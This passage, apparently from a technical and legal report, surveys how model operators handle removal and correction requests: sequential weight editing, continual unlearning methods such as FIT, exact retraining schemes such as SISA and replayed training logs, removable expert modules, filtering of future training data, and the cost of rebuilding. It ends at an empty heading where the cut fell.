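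Repeated edits seem to interfere for much the same reason as in the aligned case of the two-dimensional example. Over a series of ten corrections, later edits increasingly changed the same small set of weights, mostly in the same direction. Li and colleagues designed a method that confines edits to a fixed set of orthogonal directions and discourages reuse of the most used ones. With this method, 96% of the answers were still right after 100 corrections.

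MEND exaggerates the contrast. It uses a second model, trained on the original weights, to turn each correction into a weight change. Its predictions become unreliable once the weights have changed, so *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) left MEND out of its sequential tests. But ordinary fine-tuning also fell from 100% to 26% in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so MEND's design can't be the whole explanation.

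Nikandrou and colleagues taught models to recognise things they had got wrong, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. After a series of edits to the last language layer of Qwen3-VL, a model with four billion weights, it recognised 19.2% of the items from the earliest quarter of the series and 54.4% of those from the last quarter, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones. WISE, a method that keeps edited weights apart from the originals, did not show this pattern, but it did poorly on both early and late edits, with scores of 29.6% and 24.8%.

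The algebra of the pair terms applies to any changes that an operator adds to the same matrix, so the evidence about overlapping directions should carry over to removals. These experiments can't provide evidence about shared replacements because, as Wu and colleagues point out, each inserted fact has its own answer. Tests with inserted facts may therefore underestimate the interference between removals that all use the replacement "person", or perhaps the same "I don't know".

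Success also means something different for removal than for insertion. An inserted fact is lost if the model gives any other answer, including nonsense, but nonsense counts as a successful removal unless somebody checks the quality of the answer. The fall from 100% to 1% therefore doesn't imply that 99 out of 100 removed texts would come back. Removal is harder in another respect, because the model has to withhold the text however a user words the request, whereas it has to give an inserted answer only when someone asks for it.

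The experiments with inserted facts fairly closely match the case of the man with the invented prison term, if the operator corrects his biography in the weights. They suggest that later corrections could overwrite his. The songwriter's case is more like the removals from image models, although those involved celebrities' faces rather than long, exact text such as a lyric. The four requests about news articles are a more direct comparison for her, but four is very few for an operator that expects thousands.

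## Keeping a long series of edits stable

Researchers who insert facts into language models have tested much longer series of edits than those who remove text. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted 10,000 facts one at a time into a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using two well-known editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Both methods failed after about 2,000 edits. The model gave far fewer of the inserted answers and became much worse at the unrelated task of judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. But when the researchers computed all 10,000 edits together from the original weights, the model still did well on both tests.

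The model can therefore hold 10,000 new facts, and the damage comes from how sequential methods add them. Liu and colleagues show that an operator can process requests one at a time and still get the same weights that batch editing would produce.

### Two running sums

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are "locate-then-edit" methods. They pick the layers that matter most for recalling facts and change one weight matrix in each. The matrix $W$ converts an input vector $k$, called a key, into an output vector $v$, called a value. For a fact about a person, the key is the vector inside the layer at the last token of the person's name. The method searches for a value that makes the model give the desired answer, then changes $W$ so that it converts $k$ into that value.

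Write $W_0$ for the original matrix and $r_i=v_i-W_0k_i$ for the gap between the desired and the original output for request $i$. The columns of $K_0$ are keys for knowledge that should stay the same. Batch editing looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\|(W_0+\Delta)k_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda_2\|\Delta K_0\|^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem, like the one for redirecting names in an image model, and its solution is

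$$W=W_0+BA^{-1},\qquad A=\lambda_1\sum_i k_ik_i^\top+\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top,\qquad B=\lambda_1\sum_i r_ik_i^\top.$$

Each request adds one term to $A$ and one to $B$, so the order in which requests arrive does not affect the final weights.

The sequential update follows in two lines. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total change after $j$ requests, so that $B_j=\Delta_jA_j$. A new request with key $k$ and gap $r$ gives

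$$B_{j+1}=\Delta_jA_j+\lambda_1rk^\top=\Delta_jA_{j+1}+\lambda_1(r-\Delta_jk)k^\top,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives

$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\lambda_1(r-\Delta_jk)\,k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The term $\Delta_jk$ is the change that earlier edits already make to the output for the new key. The update adds only the part of the correction that is still missing. Liu and colleagues write the usual sequential methods without this term, so in their formulation each edit adds a full correction even if earlier edits have already made part of it.

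The two procedures are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors build up when a program keeps updating its previous result. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, such a program got only 81.2% of the inserted answers right, compared with 91.3% for true batch editing. A program that stored the sums $A$ and $B$ and solved again from $W_0$ each time matched the batch score exactly, so an operator should keep these sums as well as the latest weights.

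### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on how much the matrix can grow in size after $t$ edits. In the table, $C_r$ and $C_k$ are the maximum lengths of the gaps and the keys, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$, and $\alpha$ is larger when the keys cover all input directions well. The last two columns apply each method to a model with a single weight, in which every key is 1, the preserved knowledge counts as one more key, and every edit has the same target output, one unit above the original.

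| Method | Limit on growth | Change after 100 edits | Change after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits (MEMIT) | $\frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | 50 | 5,000 |
| Counts earlier keys in $A$ (AlphaEdit) | $\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | $\frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The right change is about 1. If the method ignores earlier edits, it adds half a unit every time, so the change grows linearly. If it counts earlier keys, $A$ grows with each edit and the corrections shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, so the change grows logarithmically. In the batch-equivalent method, $A$ and $B$ grow together and their ratio settles. All the edits in this example push in the same direction, which is also the algebraic worst case for interference between pairs of edits.

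Limiting the size of the weights doesn't guarantee that the edits keep working. With the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B got 98.8% of the inserted answers right after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. One edited layer grew by a quarter over the same period, and the other four grew by 4–12%.

The proofs also assume that the keys and gaps stay bounded, which is no longer true once a model starts to break down. In a version of MEMIT that accounts for earlier keys, the weights grew much faster than logarithmically at around 6,000 edits. Several methods shrink or trim each update after computing it, but this allowed only a few hundred more edits.

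The breaking point is also not fixed at 2,000 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 20,000 edits to Llama 3 in groups of 100. The model then got 86% of the answers right on one data set but only 6% on another. Grouping the edits may have helped on the first data set, but an operator couldn't rely on it.

### Reversing a granted request

Suppose an operator has edited a model to stop it from mentioning a financial adviser's fraud conviction, and an appeal then finds that clients need to know about it. Liu and colleagues do not discuss reversals, but their formula provides one. The operator subtracts the adviser's terms from both sums and solves again:

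$$W'=W_0+\left(B-\lambda_1r_ik_i^\top\right)\left(A-\lambda_1k_ik_i^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The new sums contain exactly the terms from the other requests, so $W'$ is the matrix the operator would have if it had never granted this request.

An ordinary sequential method offers nothing similar, because it computes each edit on a model that earlier edits have already changed. Suppose the single-weight model again starts with a weight of 0. Request 1 has a target output of 3, and request 2 has a target output of 1 for the same key. A method that does not account for earlier edits moves the weight halfway to each target, from 0 to 1.5 and then to 1.25. If the operator later subtracts the first update of 1.5, the weight becomes −0.25, whereas it would have been 0.5 without request 1.

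| Method | After both edits | After reversing request 1 | If request 1 had never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential editing | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stored sums | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exact reversal requires the operator to have stored each request's key and gap, along with the sums and the original matrix. For Llama 3 8B, a key and a gap contain 18,432 numbers in total per edited layer. At four bytes per number and five layers, that makes about 0.4 megabytes per request, or 3.7 gigabytes for 10,000 requests, a trivial amount of storage for a company that runs such a model.

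The other condition, that the stored values must not depend on other edits, is harder to meet. The operator has to compute them with the original weights and treat each layer separately. MEMIT's procedure for editing several layers doesn't do this, since a change in an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on that procedure. On one data set, success after 10,000 edits was 88.8% when they computed the targets on the original model and 98.3% when they computed them on the edited model. The second approach prevents exact reversal, because each stored target then reflects the edits before it.

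Keeping the original weights also creates a legal problem, because they still contain everything that people have asked the operator to remove. An operator under an order like the Munich court's might have to keep those weights abroad or delete them, and deleting them would make exact reversal impossible.

These experiments insert facts, so they again resemble the case of the man with the invented prison term more than the songwriter's. The man's name supplies the key and the operator can choose a neutral answer as the target, whereas a lyric has no single subject or answer. Even the man's edit might miss some rewordings of a question. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the inserted answer to 84.5% of reworded questions on one data set and 49% on another.

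### Three hundred removals with FIT

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents FIT, a text-removal method that adds three steps to ordinary unlearning. The researchers tested it on five language models with 6 to 14 billion weights, sending up to 300 removal requests one after another.

FIT first filters out redundant material. Requests often share ordinary phrases, and removing the same phrase repeatedly can push the probability of its words towards zero, until the model can hardly use them. FIT therefore cuts each request into chunks and compares their embeddings with those of earlier requests. If a chunk is unlike anything earlier, FIT removes it from the model. If the chunk is similar to something earlier, FIT measures the model's loss on the whole request with and without that chunk, and still removes it if the difference is large. This second check is needed because "My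 name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" have similar embeddings, but removing Alice's details does not remove Bob's.

FIT then chooses how forcefully to remove the text. It calculates an importance score,

$$\left\|\nabla_{E(x)}L(x)\right\|_2,$$

where $E(x)$ is the embedding of the request $x$ and $L$ is the model's loss. The score is high if a small change in the embedding would change the loss a lot. Requests with low scores get a forceful method that trains the model on random labels. Medium scores get NPO, and high scores get NPO with a retain term, because a forceful method would do the most collateral damage there.

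Finally, FIT selects which layers to train. It sets the weights of one layer at a time to zero, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and restores the layer. It then trains only the quarter of the layers with the largest changes, or eight of the 32 in Llama 3 8B.

For the tests, Xu and colleagues had a language model write 600 items: invented personal details, imitation research papers and computer code, and harmful text such as rumours. They trained each model on all 600 and then removed 300 of them. A reference model learned only the other 300. The forgetting score compares the two models on the removed items:

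$$\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right).$$

$F$ combines the probability of the correct answer, its overlap with the model's answer, and the accuracy of individual tokens. $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model. A retention score applies the formula to the items the model should keep. Both scores are 1 if the edited model matches the reference and fall if it does better or worse. A model ruined by the edits therefore scores zero for forgetting, whereas in the celebrity tests a generator that drew only noise got a perfect removal score.

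The table gives forgetting and retention scores for FIT and three other methods. ALKN and O3 are also designed for sequential removal. The table omits plain gradient ascent because it scored zero on both measures in every case shown.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 60 requests | Llama 3 8B, 120 requests | Llama 3 8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain term | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
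| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| O3 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.78 |

On Llama 3 8B, FIT scored below ALKN and O3 after 120 requests and overtook them only later, as their scores kept falling and its own hardly changed. A test with ten or even 100 requests could therefore have favored a method that does worse over a longer series. The scores before 300 requests are less certain because Xu and colleagues interpolated the reference model's results at those points.

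FIT did little damage to Llama 3 8B's general abilities. The edited model scored 65.6% on MMLU, against 66.0% for the reference, and 57.0% on school mathematics, against 58.8%. On Qwen3-14B, however, the mathematics score was 74.3%, ten points below the reference.

Choosing the method by importance mattered most. Without it, the forgetting score on Llama 3 8B after 300 requests fell from 0.73 to 0.14, and the mathematics score fell to 14%. Training all layers reduced the forgetting score to 0.40, and leaving out the filter reduced it to 0.66.

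Xu and colleagues also give a reason not to make edits as small as possible. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights to four bits. If an edit changes a weight only slightly, the old and new values may round to the same number, which brings the removed text back. FIT had the best forgetting score of all the methods tested after such compression, and also after further training on a mixture of retained and unrelated data, though not after every kind of further training.

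If FIT's filter skips part of the publisher's request because the songwriter's earlier request covered it, reversing the songwriter's request would bring back text that the publisher also wanted removed, so the removal record has to link the two requests. The reversal would also be inexact, because FIT starts each round of training from the already edited model.

FIT hasn't been tested on a realistic stream of requests. Each test request covered a single short item, the researchers fixed the sequence in advance, and no model they tested had more than 14 billion weights.

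### Other ways to limit interference

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason why a series of removals does more harm than the same removals done separately. When a model unlearns one group of biographies, it partly forgets similar ones too. If a later request targets one of those, a removal of the usual strength goes too far and damages other knowledge. The researchers compared removing five groups of invented authors in sequence with removing each group separately from the original model. Even when they adjusted the strength so that the model forgot the targeted groups about equally well in both cases, it lost more of its other abilities when the removals were done in sequence.

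The ALKN method trains a copy of the model to fit the unwanted text more closely, then subtracts 80% of the resulting weight change from the original model. It sets easier training targets for text that the model has already partly unlearned. As training goes on, it also narrows the changes to 30% of the weights, favouring those that earlier removals left alone, and it slows changes to weights that earlier removals used.

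Five removals from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, lowered a combined score for other abilities from 0.52 to 0.45 with ALKN and to 0.18 with NPO plus a retain term. Removing three Harry Potter books from Llama 2 was harder, and a score for completing general text fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested series of three to seven tasks, far fewer than the 300 requests in the FIT experiments. ALKN also needs 141 gigabytes of memory on a model with seven billion weights, compared with 42 for FIT and 22 for O3.

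O3 needs so little because it doesn't change the original weights. It trains adapters, small matrices that add to the output of the original ones, and uses a detector to recognise prompts about removed material. Xu and colleagues point out that a detector error can let the model output the removed material, and that the original weights still contain it. O3 resembles a filter in both respects, and a court that treats the weights as a copy of a lyric might see little difference between the two.

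MEMOIR, a method for inserting facts, also keeps the original weights. It adds a separate memory and stores different edits in different parts of it, so they rarely overwrite each other. Liu and colleagues compared it with the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. After 10,000 edits, MEMOIR got 78% of the inserted answers and 40% of the reworded questions right, while the AlphaEdit version got 92.5% and 71%. MEMOIR did slightly better on unrelated facts, at 21.5% against 20.8%.

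Lifelong normalisation, which Ma and colleagues analyse, changes the original weights. For each edit, the method calculates a gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should move. It subtracts the running average of all gradients so far and divides by their running spread. A regression that penalises large changes then turns the result into a weight update. Interference builds up because all edits push partly in the same direction, and subtracting the average removes this shared push. Successive updates measured on GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, were almost orthogonal.

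Later edits unexpectedly worked better if the program had processed the earlier ones first, because it then had better estimates of the average and the spread. Ma and colleagues' own version, StableEdit, uses some practice edits to get these estimates early. It takes 0.1 seconds per edit, compared with six for AlphaEdit. But every update depends on the statistics and weights left by the earlier ones, so an operator can't undo one request by subtracting its update.

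The table below compares the methods by mechanism and by how far researchers have measured them. The percentages come from different data sets, so readers can't use them to rank the methods that insert facts.

| Method | How it limits interference | Measured at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-equivalent editing | Solves for all requests through two sums | 10,000 inserted facts, one per update | 91% right on Qwen3-8B |
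| Lifelong normalisation (StableEdit) | Removes the push that edits share | 500,000 inserted facts, 100 per update | 72% right on Llama 3 8B |
| MEMOIR | Stores edits in separate parts of an added memory | 10,000 inserted facts | 78% right on Llama 3 8B |
| FIT | Filters requests and adjusts the method and layers | 300 removals | 0.73 forgetting, 0.71 retention on Llama 3 8B |
| O3 | Keeps removals in adapters | 300 removals | 0.64 and 0.63 on Llama 3 8B |
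| ALKN | Uses different weights for different removals | 300 removals | 0.60 and 0.62 on Llama 3 8B |

The evidence covers half a million inserted facts but only 300 removed texts, so an operator that receives thousands of requests to remove text would be working well beyond what has been tested.

### Edit at once, in batches or from the clean checkpoint

An operator can edit the current model as soon as it grants a request, collect requests and apply the edits to the current model in batches, or redo all edits from the clean checkpoint. Suppose, for illustration, that it grants 100 requests a week that need a weight edit, and that each new checkpoint needs 12 hours of testing before release. The computing times below are based on Liu and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3 8B, where finding the key and target for one request took about three seconds and solving for five layers took another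 three.

| Policy | Computing | Testing per week | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at once | About 10 minutes a week | 1,200 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Weekly batch on the current model | About 5 minutes a week | 12 hours | 4 days | 7.5 days |
| Weekly rebuild from stored sums | About 5 minutes a week | 12 hours | 4 days | 7.5 days |
| Weekly rebuild by fine-tuning | Repeats all earlier removals: 5,200 in the last week of the year | 12 hours | 4 days plus training | 7.5 days plus training |

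Exposure here means the time from granting a request to releasing the edited model. A temporary filter can cover most of this period, so the main concern is how much gets past it.

Testing makes it impractical to edit the model as soon as each request arrives. A week has 168 hours, so 1,200 hours of tests a week would keep more than seven sets of test machines running day and night. An immediate edit could still be worthwhile for a rare, dangerous request that a filter handles badly, such as the nerve agent instructions.

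If the operator stores the two sums, it should rebuild the model from the clean checkpoint every time. This takes no more computation than adding a batch to the current model, and it avoids both accumulated damage and the problem with reversals. A weekly schedule also leaves time to meet legal deadlines. With monthly releases, some people would wait longer than the month that European privacy law normally allows, which matters if a filter alone doesn't satisfy the law.

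Rebuilding takes much more compute for removals that need fine-tuning, such as lyrics. If requests arrive steadily and the operator rebuilds $n$ times a year, it carries out $(n+1)/2$ times as many removals as it would by applying each one once. That is 26.5 times as many for weekly rebuilds, 6.5 for monthly and 2.5 for quarterly. Applying weekly batches and rebuilding quarterly would require about 3.5 times as many, which seems a reasonable compromise. But nobody has shown that removing 5,200 texts jointly works, and the image experiments that favoured batch editing stopped at 12 concepts. The operator would therefore have to compare the rebuilt model with the current one before switching.

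Stored sums become useless when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the old keys and gaps describe the old weights. The operator then has to recompute the keys and gaps from its removal records. This would take about eight hours for 10,000 requests on a model the size of Llama 3 8B, and presumably far longer on the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

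## Retraining without the removed material

An operator can delete the texts from the training data and train the model again instead of editing its weights. This is expensive, but researchers trust the result.

### The reference for deletion

A model retrained from scratch on the retain set was never trained on the removed texts, so retraining gives the desired behaviour "by definition", as Di Gennaro and colleagues put it. Researchers therefore judge other methods by how close they come to it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) write that retraining is also easy to explain to the person who asked for the removal. The evidence of removal comes from the training run. The same data can lead to different weights, so an inspector who sees only the finished weights can't tell whether the developer used the removed texts.

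Many different models fit the description "the model trained without the lyric." Suppose the lyric is the fifth of twelve texts and the training program reads texts in batches of four. If the developer removes the lyric and closes the gap, the ninth text moves into the second batch, so the last two batches both change. If the developer leaves the gap, the second batch has only three texts and the third stays the same. Both methods exclude the lyric, but they produce different final weights. The weights also depend on the random seeds (the numbers that start the program's random choices) and on the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, compared three ways of leaving out the same examples on a small model and got three different sets of weights in each of four tests.

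The strict definition of exact deletion avoids this problem by comparing distributions of possible models. But an operator that claims to have reproduced a particular model has to specify the order, seeds and schedule as well as the data.

To retrain, a developer also needs to have kept the training data, which the law may not require. According to CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from France's privacy regulator, a developer that can't identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just to answer their requests.

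### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a form of retraining that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer divides the training data at random into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

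The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. A random request misses a particular shard with probability $1-1/S$, and $K$ requests all miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^K$. The average number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right).$$

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the gain from sharding disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards. They argue that sharding is enough in practice because only about one data point in a million attracts a request. But the gain depends on the number of requests, not on their share of the data. At that rate, a billion documents would attract 1,000 requests, and all 20 shards would need retraining.

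The developer can save a little more by feeding each shard to its model in slices and keeping a checkpoint before each slice. Retraining then starts from the last checkpoint saved before the model saw the removed record. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes the worst case, in which requests remove data from the first slice of every shard, and concludes that the whole service then has to stop for retraining.

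With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast. The right category was also among the system's top five predictions 19 percentage points less often, because each model was trained on too few pictures of each category. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public data considerably reduced the loss of accuracy.

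Sharding would probably harm a large generative model more. Voting works well for choosing a category, but to write a chatbot's answer, the operator would have to run 20 models and combine their predictions for every token. Each model would have learned from only a twentieth of the text. Copies are also a problem because random division spreads them across shards. If 50 web pages contain the songwriter's lyric, her request affects 18.5 of the 20 shards on average.

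*IDSISA* (2026) tries to recover the lost quality by training the separate models to imitate a better one, but its exact guarantee covers only the retraining, not this step. SISA also has to be in place before training starts. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such schemes impractical for models that are already deployed.

### Modules that an owner can withdraw

If the developer knows who owns the data, it can put each owner's material in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts. A router selects which experts process each token.

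The developer first trains a model on public data and gives every owner a copy. Each owner adds one expert, freezes the rest of the model and trains the expert on its own data, which never leaves the owner's computers. The owner also produces a router entry, a list of numbers that describes the kind of text its expert handles. The developer then joins all the experts into one model. When an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router entry, and no further training is necessary.

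Shi and colleagues built a version with a public part and seven experts for data such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. The separation lowers quality somewhat. A smaller version scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data without restrictions scored 51.5, though that model used twice as much computing.

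An owner can withdraw only its whole collection, so to remove just the songwriter's lyric, her publisher would have to retrain its expert without it. This would take about 50 billion training tokens, a twentieth of what the public model used. If the lyric is also on ordinary web pages, withdrawing the publisher's expert leaves those copies in the public model's training data.

A withdrawn expert can also leave a small trace in the router. Shi and colleagues describe an optional last step that adjusts all the router entries together, with every expert in place, so each entry depends slightly on experts that may later be withdrawn. An operator that promises exact deletion should skip this step or repeat it after each withdrawal. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

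Many large models already use experts, but an operator usually can't delete a subject by removing the experts that seem to handle it. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested a model that uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. The researchers removed groups of experts that seemed to specialise in one language or skill, then compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of experts at random. Most of the apparent specialisation disappeared in this comparison.

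The separation therefore has to come from training, but the developer may be able to add it after the original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moved dangerous knowledge in existing models into new experts that an operator can remove. One of these models, Qwen3.5, originally answered 83.2% of questions about dangerous biology correctly. After the move, it scored 80.8% with the new experts and 32.4% without them. Removing them also lowered its score on ordinary exam questions from 80.1% to 77.2%. The separation weakened after further fine-tuning, when the model scored 42.8% on the dangerous biology questions without these experts. This method suits the researcher's nerve agent request, although it is not deletion in the strict sense.

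### Replaying a recorded training run

An operator that wants one ordinary model can save computation by restarting training from a checkpoint. Abdullah X built a system that does this and reproduces a specified run exactly.

During the original training, the program writes a 32-byte log entry for every small batch of examples. The entry records the random seed, the learning rate, the training step, the length of the batch and whether the program updates the weights after that batch. It also includes two codes for detecting errors. A separate file lists the examples in each batch in order.

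When a removal request arrives, the operator finds the first step that used a removed example and loads the latest checkpoint saved before that step. The operator then copies the training data without the removed examples and replays the log. The program inserts a dummy text with a weight of zero wherever the log lists a removed example, which keeps every other example in its original batch without affecting training.

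To make this exact, the program adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because with an average, removing one example would change how much each of the others counts. It also skips the update when a step contains only dummies, since even an update without new information can change the weights.

Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run in which the removed examples were still in storage but had a weight of zero. On the larger of two Pythia models, the replay left out a random 5% of 20,256 examples, and all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimizer state matched to the last bit. The replay was also exact for a version of Llama 3.2 with over a billion parameters, after the removal of 400 of 4,000 examples. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug that affected both would not show up in the comparison.

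For the larger Pythia model, the log and the list of examples took 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, only 1.5% less than the original run's 3,183 seconds.

There is a simple reason why the saving is so small. Suppose $K$ removed records lie at random points in a single pass through the data. They divide the training into $K+1$ stretches with the same average length, and the program can skip only the stretch before the earliest record. The average share to replay is therefore

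$$1-\frac{1}{K+1}=\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

Removing one record requires repeating half the training on average, removing nine requires repeating 90%, and removing 99 requires repeating 99%. The songwriter's lyric could account for nine records if nine pages quote it. The formula also holds only if there is a checkpoint from just before the earliest record and training makes a single pass through the data. With five passes, removing one record requires repeating 90% of the training on average, because the record first appears somewhere in the first pass.

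A developer could reduce the computation needed for retraining by leaving the material most likely to attract removal requests until the end of training. In a test where all the removed examples came late, the program had to replay only 41% of the steps. However, the developer would have to guess correctly which texts people will ask to remove.

The tests were still far from the conditions of a commercial chatbot. They all used a single chip and briefly continued training an existing model. Large models train on thousands of chips, which may add up numbers in a different order each time. Each test also handled only one request, not a series. A developer that didn't keep the log and checkpoints can't use the method.

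An exact replay also doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change. On the Llama model, scores for the deleted facts were almost the same before and after the deletion. Abdullah X draws no conclusion from this because the experiment didn't measure how much the model had learned from those examples.

### Carrying removals into the next model

Developers train new models anyway, so removing material is cheapest before the next run. An operator can block the material in granted requests from the current model's answers, then filter it out of the new training data, as OpenAI says it does.

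CNIL accepts this approach for personal data. A developer may retrain periodically to handle many requests together, and may use output filters in the meantime if it can show that they are effective and robust. The developer can refuse a request when retraining would be disproportionate, and CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks a model to stop describing their official role. The man with the invented prison term has a stronger case, because CNIL counts false claims of criminal conduct among the harms that favour the requester. CNIL also warns that progress in unlearning may oblige developers to grant requests that they can refuse today, so an operator should keep a record of refused requests too.

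Apertus is an open model from Swiss universities. Its official page, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, says the developers will address deletion requests by updating the filters on the model's training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. EPFL's *Apertus* says they also respect websites' opt-outs for data collected before the opt-out.

However, the developers made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, which had already learned from 15 trillion tokens. They added four trillion tokens for the smaller model and two trillion for the larger one. A request that arrived after the release of version 1.0 could change only the added data. Further training may weaken the model's memory of the older text, but it doesn't remove that text's influence. A company that says it filters "future training" should therefore say whether the next model starts from old weights.

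### Copies, synthetic text and descendants

A filter for training data has to find more than the page named in the request. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers trained a model and listed passages that it could complete word for word. They deleted every stretch of training data that shared a run of several consecutive tokens with one of these passages, then trained a second model from scratch. The second model could still complete some of the passages. A copy with a word changed every few words would pass such a filter, and some passages are predictable enough that a model can complete them without having seen a copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the texts its model could complete.

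Lyrics are less predictable, but people quote them. Forty reviews that each quote a different line could together contain a whole forty-line song. The operator can delete the reviews, which removes a lot of legitimate discussion, or cut out the quoted lines, which requires a program that recognises them. A sensible filter would remove full copies and long excerpts but keep single lines. The operator would then test whether the new model can reproduce the song.

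Removed material can also come from older models. Developers often train new models partly on synthetic text written by an earlier model. If that model reproduces the lyric, the lyric enters the new training data without coming from any website. The invented prison term could spread the same way. A user may also have posted the chatbot's answer online, where the next model can learn it as fact. The operator should apply its filter to synthetic text too, and generate it only with the current blocks switched on.

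Removing material from a model also doesn't remove it from models already derived from that one. *Apertus 1.5* (Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke) describes 16 compact versions of Apertus that its developers made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and by rounding the weights. A rounded copy will presumably reproduce most of the training text that the original does. What a distilled model will reproduce is harder to predict, because it depends on what the larger model generated during distillation. Customers may also have fine-tuned their own versions, starting from the old weights.

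The operator needs a list of which checkpoint each model came from, and has to replace or test each descendant after a rebuild. It can require business customers to do the same. CNIL recommends contracts that allow customers to use only a regularly updated version.

### When to rebuild

An operator that relies on filters and weight edits pays for them every month. It has to check traffic, repeat the tests for earlier removals, and accept that the model gradually gets worse. Suppose this monthly cost starts at zero after a rebuild and rises by $a$ dollars each month, and that a rebuild costs $R$ dollars. If the operator rebuilds every $T$ months, its average monthly cost is

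$$\frac{R}{T}+\frac{aT}{2}.$$

This is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2R/a}$, where the accumulated extra cost, $aT^2/2$, equals $R$. The operator should therefore rebuild when the extra cost accumulated since the last rebuild equals the cost of another rebuild.

Two models illustrate the scale of training. Shi and colleagues trained their public model, which has seven billion weights, on 512 chips for three days. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* lists 4,096 chips for a model with 70 billion weights, and LM Studio's *apertus 2509* gives the training time as three months. The table uses an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour and two invented growth rates for the monthly cost.

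| Model | Cost of a rebuild | Rebuild every, if costs grow by $50,000 a month | Rebuild every, if costs grow by $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo's public model | $92,000 | 1.9 months | 13 days |
| Apertus 70B | $22 million | 30 months | 6.7 months |

Thirty months is longer than many developers keep a model in service, so if its costs grow slowly, the operator of the larger model would do better to wait for the next model. When a new run is due anyway, $R$ includes only the cost of finding and filtering the material, so it is worth filtering out everything on the removal list before every new run.

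The rule counts only costs that a rebuild would end. If the new model might still invent a prison term for the man, the operator has to keep that filter, so the filter's cost isn't a reason to rebuild. $R$ should also include the cost of repeating the later fine-tuning and safety tests, which the table leaves out. Lost quality is the hardest cost to estimate, but the operator can compare the edited model with the clean checkpoint on the same tasks and estimate how many customers would leave because of the difference. A court order to remove a lyric from the weights would override the calculation.

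### Weights that others have downloaded

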